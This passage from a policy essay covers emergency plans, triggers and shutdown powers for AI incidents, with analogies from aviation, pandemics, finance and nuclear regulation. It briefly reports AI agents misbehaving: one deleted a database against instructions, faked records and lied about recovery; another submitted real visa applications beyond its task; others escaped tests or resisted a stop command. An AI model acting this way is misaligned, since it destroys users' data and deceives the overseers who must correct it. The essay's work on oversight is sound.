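The institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, and their wording illustrates the difficulty. Level 2 includes "isolated" incidents in real use, level 3 "multiple" ones and level 4 "widespread" ones, without giving numbers. One of the institute's cases could fit all three levels. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.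 As an isolated incident, this belongs at level 2. But the institute sees both deception and rudimentary self-preservation in it, and two indicators in one system point to level 3. The case could also fit level 4, because the criteria for that level include concealment and measurable harm.

The institute designed the levels to track overall risk, like governments' terrorism threat levels, and takes no position on the current level. A company that copied the levels into a response plan would need to add numbers. Recent Californian and federal proposals for emergency shutdowns have a similar problem. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises them for leaving the triggers undefined.

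Precise triggers can miss real incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. A trigger that required a stolen password or malicious code would not have fired, because the model used a public website in the ordinary way. A ban on contacting any site outside an approved list could have caught the incident if the developer monitored the list and the real site was not on it.

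Broader triggers catch more of these cases but also cause more false alarms. Over the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July, a trigger that fired wrongly in only one run per thousand would have produced about 141 false alarms. A developer could tolerate pausing 141 test runs, but 141 shutdowns of a service that hospitals use would be indefensible. It therefore makes sense to use broad triggers for reversible actions that cause little disruption, and to require stronger evidence for more disruptive ones.

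That still leaves events nobody imagined, which the institute calls "unknown unknowns" and counts among the main limits of its method. A plan can partly allow for them by letting anyone on duty declare an incident even when no listed trigger has fired. That person has to use judgement during the emergency, but only about whether to take a first step that is easy to undo.

### Whether anyone has used these plans

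No one has publicly reported activating any of the five plans in a real AI incident. Those from RAND, Apollo Research and Gruetzemacher are proposals, and no organisation is on duty to carry them out. Companies could have used the JCDC playbook in the incidents of 2026, but there is no public sign that they did.

China had an occasion to use its arrangements in early 2026, when the AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. The national cyber response team warned that the agent might misread instructions and delete emails or important production data. Zhang and colleagues compare these steps to emergency measures, but they describe regulators using their ordinary powers and do not report that China activated its national plan.

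Anthropic activated a commitment from its frontier safety policy when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It added protections against theft of the model and attempts to bypass its safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold. Under that approach, uncertainty was enough to trigger the promised action. However, Anthropic was preparing for a product launch and was not responding to an incident.

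## When the emergency differs from the plan

A plan for an agent that rents a cloud machine is little help when an agent submits visa applications to a government website, as an Anthropic model did in 2026. Planners can add a page for each new case, but the next incident may differ again. Disaster researchers have long disagreed about how much detailed plans help in unforeseen events, and how much organisations should instead prepare people to improvise.

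### The case against plans, and the reply

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined how governments and companies prepared for events such as a nuclear meltdown or a huge oil spill. He concluded that many of the plans were "fundamentally rhetorical". He called them *fantasy documents* because they had no chance of working but reassured the public and the organisation that someone was in control. One example is the corporate plans for cleaning up oil in Prince William Sound, Alaska, written before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989. Clarke found the accepted clean-up strategies unrealistic.

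Catastrophes of this kind are rare, so a bad plan can go unnoticed for decades. The argument applies less to a plan for stolen passwords, which a company may use every month. Among AI plans, it applies most to plans for switching off national infrastructure, which nobody has tried, and least to plans for pausing a test run.

A second criticism comes from research on how people behave in disasters. *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* cites the sociologist Kathleen Tierney's view that an event requiring no improvisation is probably not a disaster. This is close to a definition of a disaster, so it shows that plans don't cover everything, but not that improvising works. *Planning to improvise* goes further, arguing that planners still favour centralised command and discourage creativity, despite decades of evidence that improvised roles matter to an effective response.

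Defenders of planning reply that people improvise with what they already have. Kendra and Wachtendorf's *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster* describes planning and preparedness as the backbone of a response, with creativity helping responders adapt. *Training for improvisation in emergency management* (2006) treats following a plan and improvising as complementary skills, and considers following a plan most appropriate when an emergency resembles a past one. If this is right, planners need to know which preparations still help when an emergency is unfamiliar.

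### Clearing the sky on 11 September 2001

The United States had a procedure for hijackings in 2001. According to the staff statement at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), the procedure assumed that controllers could easily identify the hijacked aircraft, that officials would have time to consult their chains of command, and that the hijackers would not use the plane as a missile. The staff judged it "unsuited in every respect" to the September 11 attacks.

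After a second plane hit the World Trade Center at 9:03, regional air traffic managers acted first. Boston stopped departures. New York's manager closed the airspace there without consulting superiors, according to ABC News' *Watching Sept. 11 on a Flight Screen*. At 9:25, the national Command Center of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked headquarters whether it wanted to halt departures across the country, then issued the order while executives were still discussing it. At 9:42, the Command Center's staff learned from television that a plane had struck the Pentagon. About three minutes later Ben Sliney, who was on his first day as operations manager, told all aircraft to land at the nearest airport.

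About 4,500 aircraft were in the air. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an account from the US National Archives, reports that the sky was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m., two and a half hours after the order. The trade publication AIN put the last landing by an airliner in the continental United States later, at 2:07 p.m. Almost 75% of the planes landed within an hour, according to *For air traffic controllers, a historic achievement* (Levin, 2002). Controllers normally reroute about 20 flights an hour to new destinations, but that morning they rerouted more than 1,100 in 15 minutes, some 220 times the usual rate.

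The task was enormous, but controllers used the same methods they use in a thunderstorm. They chose new routes, radioed instructions and held traffic back from crowded airways. Sliney told the 9/11 Commission that the national halt on departures was a natural extension of the smaller ones already in force. Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy administrator, testified that the Command Center made such decisions daily. Controllers were also lucky that the weather was good and that most of the West Coast's first wave of flights had not yet taken off. Levin estimated that by late afternoon there would have been as many as 7,500 aircraft to land.

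AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) identified an existing written plan for clearing the sky, SCATANA, which was drawn up in 1971 for grounding civil aircraft in a defence emergency. It reported that officials carried out the plan's main steps without invoking it. They were probably unaware of it. AIN reported in a follow-up that the FAA later had to retrieve the document from its archives. Mola's *The Day Nobody Flew* recounts that controllers practised something similar in September 1962, when they cleared live airspace at short notice with hundreds of Air Force training jets standing in for airliners, but that they soon stopped rehearsing and the procedure was forgotten. The forgotten plan cannot have saved any time, and it is unknown whether a rehearsed one would have taken less than two and a half hours.

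The military also improvised that morning, and failed. Its longest warning of the day was nine minutes, before the first crash, and it got that only because Boston's controllers bypassed the official procedure and called an air defence unit directly. Fighters from Langley, Virginia, took off at 9:30 to intercept a plane that had already crashed. Their orders didn't include the target's location or distance, so the pilots followed a generic flight plan out over the ocean. They were about 150 miles from the Pentagon when it was hit.

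With United 93, the fourth hijacked plane, the delay was in deciding whether to request fighters. Controllers in Cleveland asked at 9:36 whether anyone had done so. The Command Center replied that people higher up had to make that decision. It raised the question with headquarters at 9:49, and an official there answered that everybody had just left the room. The military first heard about the flight at 10:07, four minutes after it crashed.

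Air traffic managers had used their own authority and skills their staff practised every day. Sending fighters required two organisations to combine information and approvals in a way they had never rehearsed. This difference supports the planners' reply, though the military also had the harder task.

The benefit of the fast grounding is less clear. All four hijacked planes had taken off by 8:42, before the first crash, so no halt on departures prompted by the attacks could have kept them on the ground. The orders guarded against hijackings of other planes, but none occurred. A warning to pilots might have done more. Boston asked the Command Center to send a nationwide cockpit security alert. Members of the Commission put the request at 9:16, and the hijackers took over United 93 at 9:28. The Commission's staff found no evidence that the Command Center passed the warning on. Managers there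 had divided up Sliney's duties that morning, and he testified that the request never reached him.

### Britain's influenza plan

The British government had studied one kind of pandemic closely and prepared little for any other. Its only pandemic strategy, published in November 2011, covered influenza. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, sets out the planning assumptions. Half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. For 67 million people, that gives

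67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The strategy's stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks. It described containing a new virus as almost certainly impossible. It was to rely on voluntary compliance with official advice, and it did not mention suppression, which means restricting contact enough to reverse an epidemic's growth.

Officials believed the strategy would adapt to other diseases, but when a coronavirus arrived in 2020, the government virtually abandoned the strategy. On 23 March ministers ordered people to stay at home, although there was no plan for a lockdown. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that there were no guidelines for when to impose one and no clear expectation of what it would achieve.

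The strategy looks like a fantasy document. In 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world. But the main fault Hallett found was vagueness, rather than too much detail. The strategy's table of proportionate responses was too vague to be useful because it set out what staff should expect but not who should do what.

The health service routinely used testing, contact tracing and isolation on a small scale, in a separate programme for dangerous infections. Hallett argues that if officials had considered the two programmes together, those systems would have been ready to expand. As it was, Britain had no way to expand them, whereas American controllers in 2001 could expand a routine measure within minutes.

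Matt Hancock, health secretary when the pandemic struck, told the Inquiry that planning for the wrong virus mattered much less than the doctrine of managing a disaster instead of preventing one. If he was right, a coronavirus plan with the same aim would have failed too. Hancock had an interest in blaming the doctrine he inherited, though he had been responsible for it since July 2018. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that the strategy needed a "refresh", by which they meant minor changes. Nobody had updated it with lessons from rehearsals such as Exercise Cygnus, from SARS, or from MERS, which shaped South Korea's response to COVID-19.

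Witnesses also disagreed about how much anyone could have planned. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, said her department lacked the resources to write detailed responses for every contingency. Hallett accepts that a prescriptive plan would have been of limited use, but argues that the Treasury could have listed a range of scenarios and the main economic options for each. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's top civil servant, thought his department had been "overreliant on plans, period" and now favoured flexible capabilities.

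The Inquiry's evidence does not show how many days a better plan would have saved. The government never properly tested its existing strategy, so there is no record of how long a response under it would take.

### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

After the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, the World Bank set up a fund to get money quickly to the poorest countries in an epidemic. Part of it was insurance, with investors losing money if an outbreak met stated conditions. Nobody had to judge whether an emergency existed, because the contracts defined one. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

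- at least 250 cases in total, and 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- 20 or more deaths in each of at least two countries
- exponential growth in cases, as calculated by an independent company

The 12-week condition alone ruled out an early payment. A threat that doubles every week grows 4,096-fold in that time. Deaths are also a late signal, because people catch a disease well before they die of it.

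The outbreak first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020. The company needed data up to 13 April to establish this, and announced the result on 17 April. Ten days later the fund's steering body allocated the maximum of $195.84 million among 64 countries. The last of the money arrived by 30 September, five months after the allocation, and the triggers do not explain that delay.

The insurance paid nothing for Ebola. The bank formally monitored an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo under the scheme, but the $61.4 million the fund spent on two outbreaks there in 2018 and 2019 came from separate cash. The steering body decided when to release that money, and transfers followed within days of its approval. In this fund, a committee using its judgement got money out faster than an automatic rule.

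Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) called the scheme slow and late. The bank says the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62% of the world total, when the outbreak met the conditions for a payout. This is weak evidence that the money was early, since countries that test few people report few cases. Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* notes that the payout exceeded the public money invested. The bank puts donors' premiums at $107.2 million, so the donors got a good return, but this doesn't show that the money arrived quickly.

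The exactness did have a purpose, since investors would hardly accept a contract that let officials declare an emergency at the investors' expense. A developer pausing its own tests has no such counterparty and can use a looser trigger, though it still needs one that can be detected early.

### Keeping speed without a fixed script

*All-hazards* planning starts with the tasks that most emergencies share, such as deciding who is in charge, reaching them, and finding people and equipment. Short annexes then deal with particular threats. Sir Patrick Vallance, the British government's former chief scientific adviser, gave the Inquiry similar advice, recommending "generic capabilities" instead of a specific response to every eventuality. A plan with a general title can still be narrow, as "ready for anything" was. Planners can check for this by working through a threat that the plan's writers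 did not have in mind. An AI developer whose plan assumes a stolen password could try it on the visa case.

Another approach is to write modular actions, each with its own owner, instructions and known side effects, and let responders choose which to combine. The American halt on departures worked this way, first applying to separate regions and then to the whole country. But modules can interfere with each other. An engineer who revokes every password on a machine may lock out a colleague who is copying its logs, so the plan has to record which actions must come first.

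Orders can also state the goal and leave the method to the person carrying them out, which armies call mission command. Sliney ordered aircraft to land but left pilots, airlines and controllers to work out where. According to AIN, the first suitable airport was usually the original destination. In an AI incident, such an order might be "no test agent may reach a machine outside the company by 3 p.m., and nobody deletes logs". That order would still make sense if the agent had moved to a server unknown to the duty officer. The Langley pilots had not been given the goal, so they followed a standard flight plan and flew the wrong way.

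Finally, a plan can specify when people may depart from it. US nuclear operators have such permission in an emergency. An AI developer's plan might let the incident commander skip or replace any step to prevent greater harm, provided the commander records the reason and tells a named colleague. Telling someone matters because improvising responders can work against each other. Regen (2003), in *Planning with Flexibility in Mind*, describes the difficulty as separating initiative from "freelancing".

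People who are unsure of their authority lose time even when everyone would back them. In 2004 Sliney, by then managing air traffic around New York, reported an unidentified plane approaching the city at 300 knots, or five nautical miles a minute. The air defence command asked whether he was requesting military action. He did not know if he was allowed to, and it took several minutes to establish that he was. By then the plane, which turned out to be on a photography flight, was south-east of Manhattan.

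Mendonca and Fiedrich (2004) recommend training people with surprises that no standard procedure covers, which would give them practice using this freedom. The evidence for all these designs is weaker than the evidence of what went wrong without them. None of the three cases compares a team that had such arrangements with a similar team that did not, so the time they save is unknown.

### What stays the same across AI incidents

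The agent's route is hard to predict. In 2026, agents turned a package server into a message board, and a model published malicious software during a test. At first, responders may also not know what the agent is trying to do, whether a person directed it, how many agents are involved, or who owns the machines they have reached.

Other facts vary less between incidents. An agent has to run on a computer somewhere, and it normally leaves some record of what it did. To affect other systems, it usually needs a network connection and often a password or other credential. Responders can start acting on these facts before anyone has explained the incident.

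| Action | What responders can leave for later | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Copy logs and machine memory to separate storage | The cause of the incident | Agents may already have altered the records |
| Pause the run and block new launches | Whether this is misuse, failure or loss of control | Copies elsewhere keep running; a pause may disrupt customers |
| Revoke credentials and access to the model | What the agent wants | It may hold stolen passwords that nobody has identified, or its own copy of the model |
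| Block outgoing connections from affected machines | Which outside systems it is targeting | Legitimate work stops, and remote staff may lose access |
| Move the response team to a separate channel | Whether agents can read company messages | Staff need working accounts beforehand |
| Warn the owners of outside systems | How the agent got in | Early warnings may be wrong or incomplete |

The first four need an up-to-date inventory of machines, running agents and permissions. The inventory is dull to maintain, but it helps in more incidents than a detailed script for one type of incident.

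These actions suit incidents in which an agent is doing something on a computer, but they do much less when the harm comes from what a model has told someone. Suspending a user's account stops further answers, but if that person already has instructions for making a biological weapon, the police and health authorities have to contain the threat.

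## Letting operators stop a system without asking first

Knowing which connections to block saves little time if the engineer must first find an executive to approve the block. An organisation can authorise a stop in advance in three ways. With an *automatic trigger*, software stops the system when a measurement crosses a limit. With a *duty stop*, a named person on shift may order the stop on their own judgement. With a *lapsing stop*, the person on shift may also order the stop, but the order expires after a set period unless a superior confirms it.

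Suppose a monitor shows a test agent running commands on a rented machine. An automatic trigger would cut the agent off within seconds, but it would also cut off an engineer who had rented the machine for good reasons and forgotten to record it. A person on duty can ask around first, but may be asleep or afraid of being blamed. A stop that lapses unless superiors confirm it protects customers from a hasty order that nobody reviews, but the system restarts if the superiors don't answer the phone, even if the danger remains. That might be tolerable for a service that hospitals depend on, but it makes little sense for a test run. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts defaults to a pause instead.

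### How sure the operator needs to be

Let p be the probability that the alarm is real and C the cost of stopping for a false alarm. Let L be the loss avoided by acting now instead of later, after subtracting the cost of the interruption itself. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × L. The operator should therefore stop when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

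Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, so the threshold is

p* = C/(C + L)

If a false alarm costs $50 million and a timely stop avoids a loss L of $5 billion, the threshold p* is 50/5,050, or about 1%. At that probability, 100 stops would include about 99 false alarms, which would cost $4.95 billion, and one real alarm, which would save $5 billion. The threshold depends heavily on L, which nobody knows during an incident. It is 9% if L is $500 million and 0.01% if L is $500 billion. An engineer on the night shift cannot tell a 0.01% chance from a 1% chance, so planners should do this calculation in advance and give the engineer an observable trigger.

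Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when real incidents are rare. Suppose one check in 10,000 coincides with a real incident, and the monitor catches 90% of real incidents but also fires on 0.5% of harmless checks. An alarm then has a 1.8% chance of being real. That is enough to justify stopping, even though there would be about 56 false alarms for every real one.

The formula treats each of those 56 as a separate event, but false alarms also do lasting damage because customers leave and staff learn to ignore the alarm. If each false alarm makes staff two percentage points less likely to act on the next real incident, and there is a 50% chance that such an incident occurs before their confidence recovers, the added expected cost is 0.02 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $50 million. That doubles C and raises the threshold to almost 2%, so the same alarm would no longer justify a stop without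 further evidence.

Waiting can be better than stopping the system immediately if someone can check the alarm quickly. Suppose a check takes an hour and is always right. Waiting saves C if the alarm is false and adds some damage, D, if it is real, so the operator should stop the system before the check only if p exceeds C/(C + D). If the damage so far is $1 billion and doubles every 12 hours, an hour adds about $59 million, and the threshold rises to 46%. If the damage doubles every week instead, an hour adds about $4 million and the threshold is 92%. But if an agent might copy itself somewhere unreachable within the hour, D could be the full $5 billion, and the threshold returns to 1%.

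A stop that expires on its own can keep the agent from running during the check. If the $50 million is the cost of a full day's outage and builds up evenly, a four-hour stop costs about $8 million, and the threshold falls below 0.2%.

All this assumes that the person deciding weighs the harm of stopping against the harm of waiting as the organisation would. An engineer who shuts down a service unnecessarily faces an angry manager the next morning, whereas the harm from waiting may fall on strangers and have many causes. If an employer delegates the decision but punishes honest mistakes, staff will keep asking permission.

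### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its staff left a malfunctioning system connected to the stock market. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician installing new software had missed one of eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once activated an old trading function, and on the missed server the switch still activated that function. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that tracked when this function had bought or sold enough, so the function kept sending orders. It made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

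Knight had some warning. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders, and the monitoring tool did not display the limit.

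The technology team tried to find the fault while the system continued trading. In one repair attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

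The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it built up evenly, disconnecting after ten minutes would have saved almost $360 million. Even if a needless disconnection had cost $10 million (a guess), a 3% chance of a serious fault would have justified disconnecting. However, the SEC's findings give no sign that anyone wanted to disconnect but lacked permission. The case is therefore stronger evidence for a written trigger than for delegated authority. It is also some reason to give staff the power to stop a system separately from the power to repair it while it runs, because the repair made things worse.

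### Whether market circuit breakers calm selling

US stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% trigger halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The exchanges examined these halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

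Software compares the index with the halt triggers every second, and on 16 March it registered a 7% fall at 9:30:01, one second after the market opened. The futures exchange CME had no direct feed of the halt messages, so its staff stopped trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in total during these delays. The right people were already on the call before each halt, so a manual stop probably can't be much faster than that.

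It is harder to establish whether the halts helped. Critics warn of a *magnet effect*, in which traders who fear a halt rush to sell beforehand and so bring it on. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which price swings grow sharply as the market nears the trigger, making a halt more likely, and finds support for it in market data. The worst example is China's circuit breaker, which was set at 5%. According to MIT Sloan, it tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) dates those halts to 4 and 7 January 2016.

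The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the index fell as much as 6.07% but did not reach 7%. On all four halt days it fell further after trading resumed, but it never reached 13%. Price swings soon subsided, though for most shares only to the level of the turbulent weeks around the halts. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, likewise found that traders held back just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices had seemed to fall faster as they neared the trigger, but cautioned that it was hard to know what would have happened without a trigger.

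*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes in trading around the halts. It reports larger price swings and wider gaps between buying and selling prices immediately after reopening, but also more buying of the hardest-hit shares, and concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. The evidence from March 2020 leans towards the view that the halts calmed markets, although some of the most favourable findings came from exchanges studying their own rule.

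Setting the trigger for halting trading took decades. In 1988 it was initially set at a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12%. Share prices rose so much that when the exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points in January 1997, it equalled only about 5.4%. By October it equalled 4.5%, and a fall of that size had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. The trigger halted trading on 27 October, and a second trigger then closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that both had been too low, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. The exchanges raised the first trigger to 10% in 1998, and lowered it to 7% after a sudden 9% crash in 2010 failed to set it off.

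An AI company could make the same mistake by setting a limit, such as 1,000 actions an hour, that would soon be too low if agents' normal work sped up. The magnet effect is less certain to apply to AI agents, because it depends on traders wanting to get out before a halt. An agent that knew its limit might instead stay just below it.

### The nuclear operator's permission to break the rules

The US rule for nuclear emergencies addresses a different delay, in which operators know what to do but their licence forbids it. Until the early 1980s, regulations allowed no departure from a plant's licence under any conditions. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed the rule, it gave an example from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island (NRC (1982)). Operators needed to isolate some tanks to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core, but the plant's technical specifications prohibited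 this while pressure in the cooling system was high. Nobody had foreseen the situation when writing the specifications.

The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from its licence in an emergency. The action must be immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, with no obvious way to protect them adequately within the licence. Paragraph (y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had argued for this level because ordinary operators were not trained in the reasons behind the specifications. The plant must report the departure to the NRC within an hour, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

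The NRC chose not to require its staff's agreement first. It reasoned that requiring it would shift the burden of safety from the plant to the regulator, and that the officials on site might not be qualified to judge. It also promised to penalise a departure only if the action was unreasonable in the circumstances. This promise addresses the engineer's fear of blame more directly than a general assurance of support would.

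In *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a proposed guidance document, the NRC explained that the decision passes from the senior operator to more senior staff if they are available. These staff need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. This could bring back some of the delay if operators felt obliged to look for a superior, and the person deciding could have less expertise than the operator. Some plants had used an industry template that required the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval, which guards against less expert decisions but adds a step.

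The permission was still in force in July 2026, when the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* also extended it to plants licensed under a newer set of rules. Its survival suggests that the NRC considers it workable, but doesn't show how much time it has saved. The permission also covers more than stopping a system, because the safe action at a nuclear plant may be to keep something running.

### Who may stop a model at an AI company

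AI developers' frontier safety policies contain little about who may stop a model that is already running. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks capabilities that could pose large-scale threats to national security or public safety, and uses models of each risk to guide testing. Like Google DeepMind's council approvals, this approach suits decisions that can take weeks. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes closest to a duty stop, because it sets out what on-call teams should do while they are still unsure.

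Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires its AI models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft released the 37-page draft on 14 September 2026 to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

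A model that follows such a code would shorten the execution delay, but someone would still have to decide to stop the model. If the stop command fails, as it did in Anthropic's fourth incident, the model's cooperation is not enough.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants the means of stopping an AI model to be outside the model itself. In an article posted on X on 10 October, summarised in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), he argued that companies should assume any advanced model they use could be compromised, and treat it like an employee with access to important systems. They should control what it can reach, keep tamper-proof records of its actions, and ensure that "an authorized person" can always pause it or shut it down mid-task. Each company would still have to decide who that person is and what evidence they need.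 A company could borrow from the nuclear rule by naming a qualified role, requiring a report within an hour and promising not to punish reasonable mistakes.

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can do damage, for example when it has sent only half of a company's payments or moved only half of a database. Similarly, Knight still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions after its system stopped sending orders. Operators can limit this damage by dividing work into steps that staff can undo or resume. If that cut the cost of a false alarm from $50 million to $5 million in the earlier example, the threshold for stopping would fall from about 1% to 0.1%.

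## Government power to order an AI shutdown

Authorizing an engineer to stop a model doesn't help if the company wants the model to keep running or has lost control of its systems. A government could then order a shutdown if it had the legal power and someone able to carry out the order. Legislators in Britain and the United States proposed several such powers in 2026.

The US state laws already in force mostly help officials find out what happened. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law gives developers 15 days to report incidents that pose no imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. If that limit had applied to OpenAI's alert of 27 June, the report would have been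 due on 12 July. Officials might therefore not have known about the agents in time to order a shutdown before they began taking data from Hugging Face on 11 July.

### Britain's last-resort amendment

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives, an independent and a member of Plaid Cymru. The amendment would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or AI systems running there. Passing it would not by itself create a standing authority, because the Secretary of State could not use the powers until ministers made the regulations.

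To use the power, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system is compromised, that an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk. NC12 defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

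The trigger covers both autonomous and non-autonomous causes, so officials would not have to decide whether they faced misuse or loss of control. They would still have to connect the damage to an AI system, which could take time. The trigger may also be too narrow, because it covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services. An experimental agent that escapes from a developer's private tests, as several did in 2026, might not qualify.

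The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order, explain the reasons, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. This scrutiny comes after the order, so it would not delay the decision.

NC12 addresses the execution delay by placing duties on data centres. The regulations would require operators to have the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide secure channels for the Secretary of State to use, and hold regular exercises in receiving and carrying out an order. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. These requirements are sensible after a real emergency, but after a false alarm they would prolong an unnecessary outage, and ministers who knew this might take longer to decide whether to order a shutdown.

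Breaching these duties would be an offence. The regulations could also let officials close premises or switch off systems themselves if they reasonably believed that an operator was committing the offence or might be about to. The amendment requires written notice to the operator of "the action taken" as soon as reasonably practicable, although Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes this as advance notice. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. Because court proceedings would follow the officials' action, they would not hold up an urgent shutdown. However, NC12 expressly provides this relief only against enforcement steps, so an operator that obeyed the original order might find it harder to claim compensation than one that resisted.

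### What the British government chose instead

The House of Commons had not considered NC12 by 3 June, and in September the government rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office explained that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). This is true of models that run abroad, and Britain has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). But NC12 was meant for systems in British data centres, and copies overseas do not make those systems harder to switch off. The Cabinet Office's explanation is a stronger reason to avoid relying on the power than to reject it.

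On 12 October the government announced its own measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but they did not include a shutdown power. The government said it would explore strengthening the bill and the wider rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control, and would look at how organisations could identify and report near-misses. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

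A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and it leaves the details to later regulations and consultation. Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, make developers test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. The clause could cover a foreign developer as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used the developer's model.

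These powers might help officials detect or recognise a problem sooner. Given how long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed, that could save more time than a faster shutdown order. Smith objects that regulation also delays access to useful models, including those that defenders use to find security flaws. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. Writing on 24 October, she expected Parliament's only real chance to scrutinise the clause to be the following Monday, because the government had introduced it at the bill's last substantive stage for amendments.

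### The American proposals

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that included an AI "kill switch", then revived the idea in September 2026. To use such a switch, a company would disable or slow down several technical processes rather than press a single button, as DW explains in its coverage of a federal bill. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the State of California asked officials whether it could feasibly require a kill switch for frontier models (the most capable ones) and have an independent organisation keep checking that the switch works. It also asked about widening the definition of reportable incidents to include loss of control.

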